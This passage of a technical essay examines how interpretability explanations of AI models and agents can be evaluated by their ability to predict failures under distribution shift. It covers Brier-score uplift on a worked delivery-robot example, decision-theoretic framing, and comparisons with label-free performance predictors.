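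*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a simulator with the same design as the original model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can bypass the explanations. A high score may then reflect the simulator's own ability to guess.

### What the 2026 position papers ask for

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, found that the old complaint still applied. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners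 they surveyed, about three quarters said explanations had helped at least moderately, but 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

The paper asks researchers to define the goal of an explanation, make falsifiable claims, test faithfulness, name a real use and evaluate the explanation with its intended users. It accepts automatic measures if researchers have shown that these track performance on a specific task involving people. It mainly criticises methods claimed to help users, and exempts research aimed at understanding how models work.

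*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls more directly for prediction. It argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and explains why the first two standards are not enough. Suppose that every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could be detecting "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations are falsifiable, and both would hold up in repeated tests on similar data. We can tell them apart only by testing new sentences for which they make different predictions, such as one about a female doctor.

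The paper grades four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Attention and concept bottlenecks are the two that fail on prediction. That grade seems too harsh, because attention patterns predicted which rule the bracket models would follow, and the successful prediction in Pong came from an agent built around a concept bottleneck.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want explanations to lead to decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They judge a finding by how precisely it specifies an action and how well researchers have tested that action. Predicting failures is one of several uses, because a developer could then send doubtful questions to a different system. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve", and want comparisons with ordinary alternatives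 such as prompting and fine-tuning.

These papers suggest different tests for the Pong tree. The test from *Rigorous Interpretation* would be whether the tree correctly predicted the effect of hiding the opponent. Orgad and colleagues would ask what the developers changed because of the tree, and whether they could have made the same improvement without it. Moshkovitz and colleagues would ask who needed the explanation and whether it helped that person do their job.

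### Hullman's reply from decision theory

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that such checklists leave the task too vague. If an explanation barely helps, the explanation may be poor, the task may leave little room for improvement, or the users may have had a different goal from the one the researchers scored. To tell these apart, researchers have to specify what could be true, what the user can do, what information the user has, how each result scores and how likely each possibility is beforehand.

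Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, work this out formally. Let u(a, s) be the value of action a when the truth is s. Someone who knows only the prior probabilities can achieve at best

R_∅ = max_a E[u(a, s)],

while an ideal decision-maker who also sees the information x about each case can achieve

R_X = E_x[max_a E[u(a, s) | x]].

The difference R_X − R_∅ is the most anyone could gain from using x well. If it is small, the task is a poor test of any explanation.

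The proposal was tested on an audit in which a language model, standing in for a person, had to decide whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing the auditor the five most important features from a sparse autoencoder raised its accuracy by only 4 percentage points. But an ideal auditor could have come close to the best possible result with just three features, so the explanation contained useful information that the language model failed to use.

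Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such explanations are useful only because real people and programs overlook things. An explanation based on an agent's weights could still improve forecasts of its failures after a shift, because it could reveal which rule the agent had learned, even to an ideal observer of its past behaviour.

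### How to score an explanation of an agent

These ideas can be combined into a test for an agent such as the delivery robot:

1. Fix the explanation in writing before anyone runs the agent under changed conditions.
2. List the changes and define what counts as breaking the agent, such as delivering fewer than half of its parcels.
3. Record each forecaster's probability that each change will break it.
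4. Run the agent under every change.
5. Score the forecasts.

The first step needs care because researchers can often draw different explanations from the same network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes that they list every analysis a competent person could defend, run them all and report the share that support the most common claim. If 80 of 100 analyses support that claim, it fails a standard that allows at most 10% disagreement.

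In the third step, one group should see the agent's past behaviour and another should see the same behaviour plus the explanation. A third group could receive a sham explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heat maps over the text had improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, but maps that highlighted random words had improved it by 7.

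A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score,

B = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²,

where n is the number of changes, p_i is the forecast for change i, and o_i is 1 if the change broke the agent and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true probability is q, the expected score for a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. Uplift is then

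U = B_without − B_with,

so a positive number means that the explanation helped.

Suppose the company lists four changes, and the first and third break the robot. One forecaster knows nothing and assigns each change a probability of 0.5. A second has only an explanation, and a third has only watched the robot for a day.

| Change | Broke the robot? | No information | Explanation | Behavioural baseline |
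|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line repainted to the loading bay | yes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ramp moved to a side wall | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Line covered by leaves | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Doors painted a new colour | no | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.25** | **0.0925** | **0.065** |

The explanation's score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.0925, and the behavioural baseline's is (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.065. The explanation's uplift is therefore 0.1575 relative to knowing nothing, but −0.0275 relative to the baseline.

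An explanation that loses to the baseline may still add information. A forecaster who had both, and trusted the explanation only about the repainted line, would have scored 0.0575 and beaten the baseline, while one who averaged the two forecasts would have scored about 0.077 and lost to it. The group with the explanation should therefore also see the behaviour.

Four changes are also far too few, because a single outcome can reverse the order of the scores. If the leaves had not stopped the robot, the explanation would have scored 0.1425 and the baseline 0.165. CHIVE, an existing test of this kind, is far larger, but it scores only how well forecasts rank the claims. By that measure, the explanation and the baseline here would both score perfectly, because the two harmful changes had the highest probabilities in both forecasts.

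### Predictors that use no explanation

Test accuracy is the simplest alternative to an explanation for predicting failures. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. This held across different model designs, training times and amounts of training data, though the link was weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images. Test accuracy is therefore often a good way to choose between models. But it can't distinguish models with nearly equal scores, such as those D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random seeds, or show which shift will make the chosen model fail.

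Other methods use unlabelled data from the new conditions, so they can give a warning only after the shift has begun. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 shifted data sets and 1,444 trained models. It measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched their ranking by actual accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order. The table shows two of the better methods, one that counts the answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold and one that measures how often different models agree.

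| Data set and shift | Confidence | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C: artificial distortions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++: new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Camelyon17: tissue from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds: waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA: blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert: an under-represented group of patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

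The last three data sets include groups of pictures for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can be confidently wrong about blond men, so its confidence does not predict these errors. To check whether shortcuts caused the failures, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on groups defined by object category, without a strong misleading cue. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their explanation.

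Mougan and colleagues cite theorems showing that predicting a model's decline without labels is impossible in general. Any method that tries must assume something about the shift, and that assumption can fail when the model relies on a shortcut. Explanations could be most useful in those cases, since they might identify the misleading cue. Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert would therefore be good datasets for testing whether explanations improve on these methods.

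Predictors of individual errors have also improved. *CorrectGuard* (2026) predicts when guardrails, the filters that screen text for AI systems, will make mistakes on unfamiliar data sets. Its most consistent methods were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a guardrail was right than a baseline that assumed it always was. The gain was generally smaller for more accurate guardrails. These methods don't use the guardrail's internals, so an explanation meant to predict errors should have to beat them.

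### Could running the agent be the only reliable predictor?

A forum essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that explanations will rarely predict an agent's behaviour as well as running it does. It compares advanced AI systems to ecosystems, which are often computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to find out what they will do is to let them run. If an agent is also irreducible, nobody can use its weights to predict its behaviour in an environment more efficiently than by running it there.

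A commenter replied that people could still make useful broad predictions. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. The essay's author accepts that broad predictions are possible but expects them to be limited in scope.

The reply is convincing for many failures that matter to developers. A developer usually needs to know whether a change will break an agent, not every step the agent will take. Nobody had to calculate a Pong agent's every movement to predict that hiding its opponent would hurt its play. The essay also relies on an analogy with biology and doesn't show that neural networks are irreducible.

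The objection does expose a limit of the scoring method. Researchers can score a forecast only if they eventually run the agent under the changed conditions, so good scores are only indirect evidence that an explanation will work where testing is too dangerous. Where testing is merely expensive, the comparison should account for the time and money it takes. If producing the explanation took a week, the behavioural forecaster should also get a week to run trials.

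### Prediction and understanding

A forecaster might predict well from an internal pattern that plays no part in the agent's decisions. An instrumentalist, who treats theories as tools for prediction, would be satisfied with that. A realist, who wants a theory to describe what is there, would say the forecaster had found a symptom rather than an explanation. This worry has come up in practice. In the bracket models, attention heads predicted a rule even when they seemed to interfere with it.

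Researchers often blur the distinction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists causal claims based on probes alone among common mistakes. For the paper, four language models rated up to 186 published claims and judged 34% to 51% of them stronger than the method could support. The models agreed only moderately, so these figures are rough.

Other papers question how much prediction can reveal. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation as its main measure but treats prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) treats interpretability as a formal property of a model, which researchers can check without a user study once they agree on their premises. On that view, whether people can predict the model's behavior on new inputs is a separate question.

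A good list of changes can settle part of this dispute. If a change on the list separates a symptom from the real cause, forecasts based on the symptom will fail there, and the explanation that relies on it will score lower. For example, a sentence about a female doctor would show whether the translation neuron responded to "doctor" or "male". If no change on the list separates the symptom from the cause, the score can't show which explanation is true, and forecasts for those changes will be the same either way. The difference still matters to an engineer who wants to repair the agent, so realists have good reason to ask for ablations as well as forecasts.

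### Choosing the changes and tuning to the test

Anyone who chooses the changes can influence the score. The explanation "the robot follows the yellow line" alone will score well on a list of altered lines and much worse on a list that includes ice, heavy parcels and broken cameras. Researchers also tend to publish their successes. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) finds that most studies in genomics use a single interpretability method and report only isolated successes.

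The best safeguard is for someone who hasn't seen the explanation to draw the changes at random from a published pool, and for researchers to report every result. The pool should include different kinds of changes and a reasonable mix of harmful and harmless ones. If 90% of the changes break the agent, a forecaster who always gives a 0.9 chance of failure will score 0.09, leaving little room for an explanation to improve the score. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the pool, and a good score applies only to the kinds of changes it contains.

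Researchers also have to choose the scoring rule. Suppose the company will delay a change only if a forecast exceeds some threshold. At 0.5, the explanation and the behavioural baseline in the example lead to the same correct decisions. At 0.65, the baseline is better because the explanation's forecast for leaves is too low to cause a delay. At 0.85, only the explanation's forecast for the repainted line is high enough to cause one. So the baseline's better Brier score doesn't make it the better guide for every company, which supports Hullman's point that researchers have to specify the decision first.

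Researchers may also tune their methods to whatever test becomes standard. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Srinivas, advise against a single universal benchmark because tasks and users differ. In his own paper, *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), Srinivas hopes for something closer to a universal benchmark. He wants explanation research to have a shared measure of progress, like the one the ImageNet challenge gave computer vision. He is not sure the field has produced any quantifiable claims about models that have held up.

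A shared test would make it harder to ignore failures, but everyone who builds explanation methods would soon know a fixed list of changes. Organisers could keep the agents and changes secret until researchers had submitted their explanations and forecasts, then replace them for the next round. This would take fairly little work with editable games. Researchers could still specialise in games, so a method that did well would also need testing on other kinds of agent.
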